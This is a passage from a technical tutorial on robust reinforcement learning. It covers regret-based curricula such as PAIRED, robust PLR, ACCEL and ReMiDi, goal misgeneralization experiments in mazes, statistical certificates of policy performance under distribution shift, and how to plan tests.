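4. Reinforcement learning updates the protagonist to lower this estimate, and updates the antagonist and the adversary to raise it.

Training on the domains with the highest regret tends to produce a sequence of gradually harder domains. Suppose the reward falls with time, so that solving a short maze earns a reward of 0.9 and solving a long one earns 0.5. If the antagonist solves both mazes and the protagonist solves neither, regret is higher on the short maze, so the adversary favors it. Once the protagonist has learned to solve the short maze, the adversary has to find a harder domain to produce high regret.

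The estimated regret can be too low or too high. If both agents fail in a solvable domain, the estimate is zero and the adversary gets no reward for choosing that domain again. If a domain's reward is 0 or 1 purely by chance, the antagonist's best episode usually scores 1 while the protagonist averages 0.5, so the estimate is about 0.5 even though the true regret is zero.

Dennis and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the protagonist has the smallest possible maximum regret if the antagonist and the adversary jointly make their best response to it. Without assuming this coordination, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every domain, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

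On hand-designed mazes that the agents had never seen, PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder one in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary that simply minimized the protagonist's return solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with randomization solved neither. In a test closer to the drone's problem, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers raised the limit on these forces over the first 300 rounds and then removed it. The return-minimizing adversary then made hopping impossible and the robot's reward fell to zero, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable. The robot trained with PAIRED also performed better with new values of mass and friction.

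### Robust PLR and ACCEL: keeping a list of hard domains

Robust prioritized level replay (robust PLR), from 2021, has no learned generator. It stores a fixed number of domains in a buffer and alternates between two operations, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe for their own version:

- Search: draw new domains from an ordinary training distribution, run the current policy there without training it, estimate its regret, and keep the domains with the highest estimates.
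- Replay: draw domains from the buffer, train the policy on them, and update their regret estimates.

Their buffer held 4,096 mazes, and the program ran two searches for every replay on average.

ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), from 2022, adds a third operation. After each replay, it randomly changes the domains it has just used, estimates the policy's regret in the new versions, and keeps those with the highest regret. If the drone has high regret in a wind of 12 metres per second, ACCEL might try 11.5 and 12.5 next. Robust PLR would find similar winds only by random sampling.

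Neither method trains an antagonist, so both need another way to estimate regret. *TRACED* (2025) describes two estimates used with robust PLR. The first, positive value loss, is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\left(\hat A_t,\,0\right),$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode and $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the episode went from step $t$ than the agent's own value estimate predicted. If the agent expected 0.2 and earned 1, the difference of 0.8 counts. If it expected 0.8 and earned 0, nothing counts. The second, maximum Monte Carlo, uses the highest return so far in that domain as a stand-in for the best achievable one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar estimate, the highest return ever recorded in the domain minus the current policy's average return there. Both approaches can overlook a solvable domain that the agent has never solved.

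*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead favours domains that the agent solves only some of the time, a property it calls learnability. These domains give the agent both successes and failures to learn from. One such score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, and it is highest at $p=0.5$. A solvable domain where the agent always fails has the highest possible regret but scores zero, so the equilibrium argument for minimax regret no longer applies.

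### How a high average can hide the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the game to goal misgeneralization, in which a policy remains competent in new domains but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner instead. The corner is a proxy goal, and pursuing it earns full reward as long as the cheese is there.

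We call a domain revealing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. We assume that in every other domain, all policies optimal for the proxy goal are also optimal for the true goal. Revealing domains make up a share $\alpha$ of the domains in training and a larger share $\beta$ of those in use.

The first theorem concerns average return. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and suppose training can find any policy whose average return is within $\epsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\epsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal optimally in use, and its average return there falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best. One example is a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere, at the true goal's expense in every revealing domain. It loses nothing in the ordinary training domains and at most 1 in each revealing one,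 so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=\epsilon=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.8$, it loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.72 in use. Training won't necessarily find this policy, but there is little reason to reject it based on its average return in training.

The second theorem concerns regret. If a policy's maximum regret is within $\epsilon$ of the smallest possible, then for every distribution $\Lambda$ on the family,

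$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[J(\pi,\theta)\right]\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[J(\pi',\theta)\right]-\epsilon.$$

The proof assumes that the policy observes which domain it is in. A single policy can then act optimally in every domain, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. The trained policy so has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ in every domain, and hence on average under any distribution of domains. Conversely, a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal under every distribution has a maximum regret of at most $\epsilon$. If the adversary finds only a distribution whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest, the guarantee weakens to $\epsilon+\eta$.

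The second theorem gives a stronger guarantee because it requires more of training. A maximum regret of 0.01 rules out failure in even one domain, and the theorem doesn't show that any algorithm will meet this requirement.

The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal or which domains reveal it, but the simulator must be able to produce such domains, and the reward must be correct in them. If the reward function mistakenly rewards the mouse for reaching an empty corner, no choice of mazes will correct its goal.

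Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that when the policy can't observe the domain, the permitted shortfall becomes $\epsilon+g$, where $g$ is the smallest achievable maximum regret minus the smallest achievable average regret under the distribution in use. For the drone, the smallest maximum regret is 1.5. In a valley that is always calm, the smallest average regret is zero, so $g=1.5$, and the middle route earns exactly 1.5 less than the short one. With three equally likely winds, the smallest average regret is 1, so $g=0.5$, and the middle route's actual shortfall is 0.33.

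### Three tests in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these predictions in three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid, where the agent could see the whole layout. They varied the share of revealing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the policies on revealing mazes. The last column gives the approximate share of revealing mazes needed for agents trained with randomization to learn the true goal.

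| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Revealing mazes | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

In the third environment, opening a chest uses up a key. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was nearly always sensible. Revealing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that went out of its way for every key wasted time. Policies trained below these shares had learned the wrong goal. They still did well in ordinary mazes, but in revealing ones they tended to reach the corner or the dish, or to carry too many keys.

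The researchers compared randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL, each with two estimates of regret. One estimate used the highest return recorded so far, and the other used the true maximum return for every maze, which a designer can rarely compute outside a simple test. In the corner environment, all four combinations learned the true goal when 1% of the mazes were revealing, and some learned it with fewer. ACCEL with the true maximum was robust in all three environments at every share of revealing mazes above zero. At the lowest of these shares, random sampling would produce only about 16 revealing mazes in 1.6 million.

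Every regret-based method did worse as revealing mazes became rarer. The second theorem makes no exception for rare domains, but the adversary can only keep mazes it has found. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits changed walls and positions but never turned an ordinary maze into a revealing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL learned the true goal in the cheese environments even with no revealing mazes in the training distribution. A designer using ACCEL should check that its edits can produce every domain in the family.

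The regret-based methods also took about twice as long to train in the cheese environments, because searching requires extra simulation. Longer training did not make up the difference for randomization in the dish environment, where most regret-based methods given 200 million steps still did better at the lowest shares than randomization given 1.5 billion. The thresholds depend on the details of the test. In the dish environment, the agent's observation marked the dish in six layers and the cheese in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When the dish also had a single layer, even randomization was fairly robust at small shares.

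Randomization beat ACCEL in one case, the keys environment with regret estimated from recorded returns. Chests are scarce in revealing mazes, so an agent that collects too many keys rarely does well there by accident, and its highest recorded return stays far below the true maximum. Suppose the agent averages 1.0 in a revealing maze where 2.5 is possible, but has never earned more than 1.1. The estimated regret is 0.1, while the true regret is 1.5. An ordinary maze where the agent averages 2.0 and once earned 2.4 has an estimated regret of 0.4, so the adversary keeps the ordinary maze and discards the revealing one. ACCEL then fills its buffer with edited copies of ordinary mazes. The poor estimate harmed ACCEL even more than it harmed robust PLR, apparently because ACCEL can search more freely for mazes with high estimated regret. Randomization doesn't use a regret estimate, so it continued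 to train on revealing mazes at their original share.

### When the highest regret cannot be reduced

Even a perfect regret estimate can leave a policy badly trained. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the reward is 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can do no better than guess, so its average reward is 0 and its regret is 1 in each maze. The family also contains ordinary mazes where the reward is 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, so their regret never exceeds 0.9.

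The adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and stops choosing ordinary mazes. A policy that fails every ordinary maze has the same maximum regret, 1, as one that solves them all. The two are equally good under the minimax objective, so learning stagnates. Replacing regret with a learnability score such as $p(1-p)$ doesn't solve the problem, because a maze that the agent solves half the time by guessing gets the highest possible score.

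In another test, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64. The reward was 1 for a correct pull and −1 for a wrong one, and the simulator multiplied both by 10 whenever it hid the answer. Random guessing with a hidden answer gives a regret of about 19.7, while the regret with a visible answer is at most 2. Given perfect regret values, Robust PLR trained the agent almost entirely with the answer hidden. The resulting agent did little better than chance even when it could see which lever was correct.

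Beukman and colleagues refine the objective by solving a series of games:

1. Find an equilibrium of the original game, and note which domains the adversary chooses.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour after every history of observations and actions that could occur in those domains.
3. Remove those domains and play the game again on the rest, changing the policy only after other histories.
4. Repeat until the adversary has chosen every domain.

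The policy keeps its original bound on maximum regret, and each round either lowers the highest regret among the remaining domains or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a light on the drone's launch pad comes on only in moderate wind. In the original game, the adversary chooses calm air and strong wind, and the policy takes the middle route there, with a regret of 1.5. When the light is on, minimax regret still permits the middle route, with a regret of 1. In the next round, the policy switches to the short route when the light is on, since that route has no regret in moderate wind.

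Their algorithm for this, ReMiDi, solved the lever task perfectly when the answer was visible. They also tested it on four simulated robots. Some domains altered the effect of the robot's actions, and others required an action that the robot had no way of knowing. Robust PLR concentrated on the second kind. On undisturbed walking, ReMiDi scored between 193 and 344, depending on the robot, and robust PLR scored between −50 and 126.

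The researchers designed all these tests to have regret that no policy could remove. They acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well everywhere. ReMiDi also needs to know whether a history is possible in the domains already chosen, which restricts it severely when observations are noisy. If gusts can occur in any wind, though with different probabilities, almost every history is possible in every domain, so the later rounds can change almost nothing. The method helps most when an observation rules some domains out completely, as the light does.

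### What low regret requires an agent to know

An agent that keeps its regret low across enough different domains must have learned something about how its environment works. Richens and Everitt prove a precise version of this claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph of which variables directly influence which, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. As in Ceriscioli and Mohan's model, a change of domain is an intervention. A local intervention replaces a variable's value $v$ with some $f(v)$, regardless of the other variables' values, and a mixture applies different interventions with stated probabilities.

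If an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every mixture of local interventions, its policies for those mixtures are provably enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence its reward. The model is exact when $\delta=0$. When $\delta>0$, it may omit weak causal links, and for small $\delta$ the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$. Conversely, an accurate enough causal model is provably sufficient to find policies with low regret.

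The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose a drone chooses between the short and long routes without seeing the wind, which is either calm or strong. The two routes have equal expected returns when the probability of strong wind is 4/7. An observer doesn't know the usual probability $p$, but can ask which route the drone would take if some intervention forced the air to be calm with probability $q$. If the drone switches from the long route to the short one at $q=2/7$, then

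$$\left(1-\tfrac27\right)p=\tfrac47,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=0.8.$$

A drone that never chose the worse route must have had this information in some form. If its regret could be as high as 0.5, it might switch a little too early or too late, and the observer's estimate of $p$ could be between about 0.71 and 0.91.

The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must have low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it can't observe.
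- Its decision must not influence the environmental variables that affect its reward. Choosing a route doesn't change the wind, for example.
- The best policy must depend on the probabilities of the environment's states. A drone with a perfect wind gauge fails this condition, since the best route for each wind is the same however often that wind occurs.
- The model must include every common cause of its variables, each variable must have finitely many values, and the reward function must be known.

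The result covers "almost all" environments, which excludes finely tuned cases such as a variable that changes the spread of the reward but never its average. The proof assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred, but the result also applies to agents that cope without that information, because they could also cope with it.

The second condition excludes most reinforcement learning problems, because an agent's actions usually change its state. A drone, for example, changes its own position and battery charge as it flies. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such problems, since they use the condition mainly to simplify the proof, but they don't prove that it does. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a deep reinforcement learning agent with low regret across a range of winds has a causal model of its environment. A simulator that varies only wind and friction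 also covers far fewer shifts than the first condition requires.

The theorem shows that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions, which is possible even if the neural network contains no recognizable copy of the model and doesn't reason with one. Richens and Everitt demonstrated the reconstruction on 1,000 small synthetic environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables.

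The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. If two causal models fit the training data equally well but require different decisions after a shift, the agent can't learn from that data which decision is right. The designer then needs data from interventions, or justified assumptions about what causes what.

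## Certifying a trained policy for unseen domains

Many of the guarantees so far depend on how well training worked, for instance on whether it reached a small maximum regret, and a designer can rarely check that. A designer can more easily run the finished policy in some new domains and calculate from the results how often it will fall short. The training method then doesn't matter, but the new domains must come from the same distribution as the domains where the policy will be used.

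### The lowest of N returns

Fix a policy $\pi$ and draw $N$ fresh domains $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ independently from the deployment distribution $p$. Suppose for now that the designer can compute the expected return in each one exactly. The lowest of these returns, $\tilde J=\min_i J(\pi,\theta_i)$, becomes the stated performance level. The violation risk is the probability that a newly drawn domain gives the policy less than this:

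$$r(\pi,\tilde J)=\Pr_{\theta\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\theta)<\tilde J\right].$$

To bound it, rank all domains by the policy's return and mark off the worst ones, up to a total probability of $\epsilon$. If even one of the $N$ samples lands in the marked group, $\tilde J$ is no higher than that sample's return, so the domains below $\tilde J$ all lie in the group and the risk is at most $\epsilon$. The risk can exceed $\epsilon$ only if every sample misses the group, which happens with probability $(1-\epsilon)^N$. Setting this equal to $\eta$ gives

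$$\epsilon=1-\eta^{1/N}.$$

With confidence $1-\eta$, the violation risk is therefore at most $\epsilon$. For 300 test domains and 99% confidence, $\epsilon=1-0.01^{1/300}\approx0.015$. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 459 domains. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases this to only 688, but lowering the bound to 0.1% at 99% confidence takes 4,603. The number of domain parameters doesn't enter the formula, so a simulator with 50 uncertain quantities needs no more test domains than one where only the wind is uncertain.

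The risk accounts for an unlucky day in deployment, while the confidence accounts for an unlucky sample of test days. Suppose the drone takes the short route, which earns 10 or 8 on most days but only 2 in strong wind, and the wind is strong on 2% of days. There is a 0.2% chance that 300 test days include no strong wind. The designer would then certify a return of 8 with a risk of at most 1.5%, which is wrong because the true risk is 2%. The 1% allowance for error covers such cases. If the wind is strong on only 1% of days, the test misses it about 5% of the time, but the certificate is still correct because the true risk is below 1.5%. The certificate doesn't limit how far the return drops on a bad day in either case.

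### Why the domains must be fresh

The marked group depends on the policy, so the argument fails if the policy depends on the test domains. A drone that has memorized a safe route through each of 300 training cities and flies straight ahead everywhere else has an excellent lowest return over those cities, but it may crash in a new one. Choosing among finished policies causes a milder version of the problem. If the designer tests 20 candidates on the same 300 domains and keeps the best, any of the 20 may have been lucky. Dividing $\eta$ by 20 restores the guarantee but raises $\epsilon$ from 0.015 to 0.025.

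Some designs can be certified without fresh data. The scenario approach, a method from control theory, bounds the probability that a design computed from samples will fail in a new case. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (2026) describes the approach's distinctive feature as certifying designs without a separate test set. The level $\tilde J$ is a simple design of this kind. It is the largest number that satisfies $\tilde J\le J(\pi,\theta_i)$ for every sample, so a single sample determines it. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) bounds the risk of a predictor from its own training data, using a statistic called complexity, which is roughly the number of samples that shape the result. The theory covers designs that solve certain optimization problems. In deep reinforcement learning, every training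 episode may have changed the network's weights, so the designer has no small complexity count to use and should set domains aside for certification.

### Domains known only through trajectories

A designer usually can't compute $J(\pi,\theta_i)$, because the transition probabilities of a sampled domain are unknown too. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extend the certificate to domains that the designer knows only from recorded trajectories, such as a drone's test flights on different days. Their main method assumes finitely many states and actions, and a known list of which transitions are possible. It has five steps:

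1. Split the sampled domains into a training set and a verification set, and train a policy on the first by any method.
2. In each verification domain, record trajectories and count how often each action led to each next state.
3. Turn each frequency into a confidence interval. This produces an interval MDP, which has a range for every transition probability instead of a single value. The ranges are wide enough to contain the true domain with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
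4. Find the policy's worst-case performance over the interval MDP by robust dynamic programming, the backward calculation used for robust MDPs.
5. Take the lowest of the $N$ results as the guaranteed level $\tilde J$.

Suppose an action succeeds in 900 of 1,000 trials, and the designer accepts a one in 100,000 chance that the confidence interval misses the true success probability. The interval then runs from about 0.85 to 0.935. If a flight needs five successes in a row, the chance of arrival at the observed rate is 59%, but the method can certify only 44%. With 90,000 successes in 100,000 trials, it can certify almost 58%. More trajectories bring $\tilde J$ closer to the true performance, while more domains lower the violation risk.

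The lower bounds in step 4 are themselves uncertain. With $\alpha=0.0001$, all 300 hold with probability 0.97, and the 3% chance of an error already exceeds a total allowance of 1%. The theorem therefore requires only $K$ of the $N$ bounds to hold, and treats the other domains as if the policy had violated the level there. The risk bound $\epsilon$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-K}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}=\eta-\Pr\left[\text{more than } N-K \text{ bounds fail}\right],$$

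where each bound fails independently with probability $\alpha$. If $\alpha=0$ and $K=N$, this reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^N=\eta$. The designer can try every $K$ and keep the smallest $\epsilon$. For 300 domains at 99% confidence, $K=299$ gives about 0.022. The paper reports 0.027, which is close to the value for $K=298$, so its published bounds may be slightly looser than the theorem allows.

In the drone benchmark, a drone crosses a three-dimensional space with obstacles, and 15 parameters determine how likely it is to drift off course in different places. Performance is the probability of reaching the target zone without a crash. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker sampled 300 training and 300 verification domains, with up to a million trajectories in each. The policy's true performance in the worst verification domain was 0.7110, a value the algorithm did not have access to. The algorithm used the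 trajectories to compute a guaranteed performance of 0.7100, with 99% confidence that the probability of falling below it in a new domain was at most 2.7%. When the policy was tested in 1,000 new domains, it fell below 0.7100 in 0.3% of them.

Most of the difference between 0.027 and 0.003 comes from requiring 99% confidence. A new domain is equally likely to take any rank among the 301, so the average risk that it falls below the lowest of the other 300 is 1/301, or 0.0033. The bound is higher because it must hold in 99 out of 100 repetitions of the whole procedure, including most of the unlucky ones.

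A designer can also discard the $k$ worst domains and certify the lowest result among the rest, which raises both the guaranteed level and the risk. The table shows the effect in the drone benchmark, next to the bound for 300 domains with exactly known returns:

| Domains discarded | Bound with exact returns | Reported bound | Violations in fresh domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
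| 5 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.057 |

Suppose four of 300 test days have strong wind. For a drone on the short route, discarding the five worst days raises the guaranteed return from 2 to 8, and the risk bound (with exact returns) from 1.5% to 4.3%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a return of 2 would be for the company. The designer should fix $k$ before seeing the results. A designer who instead tries three values and picks the most attractive one has to divide $\eta$ by three.

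The guaranteed level is a probability in this benchmark, so a drone in a domain that meets it may still fail on up to 29% of flights. The overall chance of a safe arrival is at least 0.973 × 0.71 = 0.69. A policy can also have a valid certificate and still be useless. In a benchmark with a semi-autonomous vehicle, a policy trained by robust meta-reinforcement learning had a guaranteed success probability of 0.0002, compared with 0.7767 for one trained on interval MDPs. The risk bound was 0.027 for both. The ranking was reversed on another benchmark, where the agent must reach the end of a chain of states. There, the guarantee was 128 expected steps for the policy trained by meta-reinforcement learning and 487 for the one trained on interval MDPs.

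Interval MDPs become impractical when a robot has cameras and continuous joint angles. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues compute each lower bound from the returns of recorded episodes, without a model. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound 0.068 below the mean of 1,000 episodes at $\alpha=0.0001$. The number of episodes needed doesn't grow with the number of states, and the policy may depend on its history. For tasks with no fixed end, the score of a partial run must never exceed that of the complete run, because otherwise a failure after the recording stops could make the bound too high.

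### PAC-Bayes bounds on the average cost

PAC-Bayes bounds let a designer train and certify on the same domains. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In exchange, they apply to a distribution over policies and limit only an average. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, brought them to robots in new environments. Let $C(\pi,\theta)$ be a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Before seeing any domain, the designer chooses a prior distribution $\mu_0$ over policies. Training then produces another distribution $\mu$, and the robot uses a policy drawn at random from it. With probability at least $1-\eta$ over the training domains,

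$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\left[C(\pi,\theta)\right]\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\left[C(\pi,\theta_i)\right]+\sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)+\log(2\sqrt N/\eta)}{2N}}.$$

Training minimizes the sum of the two terms on the right. The first is the training cost. The second grows as training moves $\mu$ away from the prior, which limits the benefit of memorizing the training domains. With a uniform prior over 50 policies, 100 domains and $\eta=0.01$, the second term is 0.19 if $\mu$ stays uniform and 0.24 if it settles on a single policy.

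Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that drove among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, guided by a distance sensor. The 50 policies differed in how sharply they steered away from nearby obstacles. The final certificates use a tighter form of the inequality, and the true costs come from 100,000 fresh environments:

| Training environments | Bound on collision probability | Estimated true value |
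|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

The first row implies that the training cost was at most about 0.05, so it considerably understated the true collision rate, while the bound did not. The bound also compares well with a separate test, which would require another 100 environments. Nine collisions in those environments would give a 99% upper limit of about 0.18 for a fixed policy.

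A policy with a weaker certificate can still perform better. When Majumdar and colleagues let the steering rule vary continuously, the bound with 100 environments rose to 0.224, while the true collision rate fell to 0.075. They also tested a policy on a real drone, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% based on 1,000 simulated environments. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, since a drone with a true success rate of 72% would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

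A violation-risk certificate applies to one policy and limits how often its performance in a new domain falls below a stated level. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average over domains and policies, so a low average could include a few domains where the robot nearly always crashes. Some policies could also be worse than the average. With a bound of 0.178, up to half of $\mu$'s probability could fall on policies whose collision rate exceeds 0.356. A designer who must approve one neural network should therefore prefer a violation-risk certificate, while PAC-Bayes is more attractive when there are too few domains to set any aside.

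Both need independent samples. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, emphasizes that a PAC-Bayes guarantee depends on how the data were generated. Three hundred flights in one stormy month are not 300 independent draws from a year's weather. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) allows for dependence between successive steps of a run by using the run's mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting point continues to affect it. The resulting bound gives informative certificates for Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). But a long run in one valley contains no information about the wind in another, however well it is analysed.

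*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "policy certificate" in yet another sense, to mean an upper bound on how far the current policy falls short of the best one in the MDP where the agent is learning. A designer can use such a certificate to decide when to stop collecting data in that MDP, but it doesn't cover domains the agent hasn't entered yet.

### What survives a change of distribution

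Suppose the verification domains came from $p$, but the target will come from another distribution $q$. Let $V$ be the set of domains where the policy falls below $\tilde J$. The certificate limits $p(V)$ to $\epsilon$. The probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to $V$ differ by at most their total variation distance, so

$$q(V)\;\le\;p(V)+D_{\text{TV}}(p,q)\;\le\;\epsilon+D_{\text{TV}}(p,q).$$

If instead no domain is more than $\kappa$ times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, adding up the probabilities over $V$ gives

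$$q(V)\;\le\;\kappa\,p(V)\;\le\;\kappa\,\epsilon.$$

The confidence stays at $1-\eta$ because the sample is needed only to establish that $p(V)\le\epsilon$. In the drone benchmark, a distance of 0.2 raises the risk bound from $\epsilon=0.027$ to 0.227, while $\kappa=5$ raises it to 0.135.

More testing helps with only one of these limits. With $\kappa=5$, a designer who can compute returns exactly can bring the risk back to 1% by testing 2,301 domains. With a distance of 0.2, the bound stays at or above 0.2 however many domains are tested, because $q$ might put a fifth of its probability on bad domains that $p$ never produces.

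When the drone company moved to the coast, strong-wind days rose from 20% to 50% and calm days fell from 50% to 20%, so the distance is 0.3 and $\kappa$ is 2.5. The two bounds are 0.327 and 0.068, and the designer can use the smaller one. If the coast also has a kind of storm never seen inland, no finite $\kappa$ exists and only the first bound applies. Neither bound is much use for a single valley chosen from a continuous range of winds. All of $q$'s probability then falls on one domain, so the distance is 1, and a policy certified across many valleys may still fail in that one.

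A limit on KL divergence falls between these two cases. Majumdar and colleagues extended their bound to every $q$ whose KL divergence from $p$ is at most a chosen amount. They tested it with obstacles that were larger in use than in training, which gave a divergence of 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the bound on the collision rate was 0.197, and the actual rate in the new environments was 0.082. The ordinary bound for the old environments was 0.070. A KL divergence of 0.0819 permits a total variation distance of up to 0.20, so adding that distance to the ordinary bound would have given about 0.27.

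Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that the penalty for a shift in this earlier approach doesn't depend on the policy. They use Wasserstein distance instead. Let $L_\pi$ be the most that a policy's cost can change per unit of change in the domain. For every $q$ within Wasserstein distance $w$ of $p$, the average cost is at most the average under $p$ plus $L_\pi w$. A PAC-Bayes term then accounts for the finite sample:

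$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\left[\hat C(\pi)+L_\pi w\right]+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\left[\sigma_\pi^2\right]\left(D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)+\log(N/\eta)\right)}{N-1}}.$$

Here $\hat C(\pi)$ is the average training cost, and $\sigma_\pi$ limits how widely the policy's cost varies, but the cost itself needs no upper limit. Suppose one controller has an average training cost of 5 and $L_\pi=3$, while another has a cost of 5.2 and $L_\pi=1$. With $w=0.2$ and the last term equal for both, the first scores 5.6 and the second 5.4, so the designer should choose the less sensitive controller.

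The designer must still supply $w$. Herceg and Antunes show how to compute bounds on $L_\pi$ and $\sigma_\pi$ for linear systems with random disturbances, where the shift changes the disturbances but not the system's equations. Their certificate therefore suits a change in gusts better than a change in the drone's mass. It also does not apply directly to a collision cost, which jumps from 0 to 1 on contact and so has no finite $L_\pi$.

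A safety margin avoids that difficulty. Suppose the designer certifies that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ under $p$, the policy meets its level in the sampled domain and in every domain within a distance $r$ of it. Turning $p$ into $q$ moves probability by an average distance of at most $w$, so by Markov's inequality at most a fraction $w/r$ of it moves farther than $r$. The risk under $q$ is then at most

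$$\epsilon+\frac{w}{r}.$$

If $\epsilon=0.015$, the margin is 1 metre per second of wind and the average shift is 0.1, the bound is $0.015 + 0.1/1 = 0.115$. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) gives a guarantee of this form for predicting which states a system can reach, with an extra term that depends on the same ratio of shift to margin. Campi and colleagues also use their results on perturbed data to derive limits on risk after a change of distribution, with simulator-based design as one intended use. A wider margin reduces the penalty for the shift but usually lowers the level that the policy can meet.

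A designer who can't justify a limit on the size of the shift can certify the policy separately in each domain on a list. *CORE-RL* (2026) does this for a simulated car at nine combinations of mass and friction, with 10,000 episodes in each, and divides the permitted probability of error among the nine tests. With mass and friction both at 75% of normal, a policy trained with PPO failed in 19.3% of episodes, nearly always by breaking the safety limit rather than missing its goal. The upper bound on its failure rate was 20.3%, far above the permitted 5%, so it did not pass. These certificates need no distribution over domains, but they cover only the nine listed settings. Extending them to the settings in between requires evidence that performance changes smoothly with mass and friction.

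## Testing a policy and diagnosing its failures

A certificate gives an upper bound on how often a policy will fall short in new domains. To repair the policy, a designer also has to find out where and why it falls short by testing it in deliberately chosen domains.

### Where to test

A test plan should cover the following, using domains that played no part in training or in choosing between policies:

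- unseen domains inside the training range, drawn at the frequencies expected in use;
- corners of the range, where several parameters are extreme at once;
- domains just outside the range, in small steps;
- episodes in which the domain changes partway through.

Random sampling rarely reaches the corners, where every parameter is near one end of its range. If five parameters vary independently and uniformly, only $0.2^5$ = 0.032% of domains have all five in the lowest or highest tenth of their ranges, so a random sample of 300 contains none about nine times in ten. A designer can test all 32 corners of five parameters, but the ball-balancing plate, with 21 uncertain quantities, has over two million. Eight well-chosen tests at the plate's corners can include every high–low combination for every pair of quantities, although they could miss a failure that requires three extremes at once.

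Combined disturbances can hurt a policy's performance much more than single ones. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied several disturbances at once to a simulated hopping robot and a pushing arm. Even the two strongest algorithms scored less than half of what they did without disturbances, and less than they did under any single disturbance.

Testing in small steps outside the range shows whether the return declines gradually or collapses. The size of a disturbance is a poor guide to its effect. In another RobustRLlib test, a camera-guided robot had to insert a battery into a computer mouse. Blurring the images cut its performance to a third, while changing the brightness barely reduced it, even though this altered the images seven times as much.

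Changes during an episode need their own tests because a drone that measures the wind only at take-off can pass every test in which the wind stays constant. The designer should vary when the wind changes and by how much. Running each episode twice with the same random numbers, once with the change and once without, isolates the effect of the change.

### What to report

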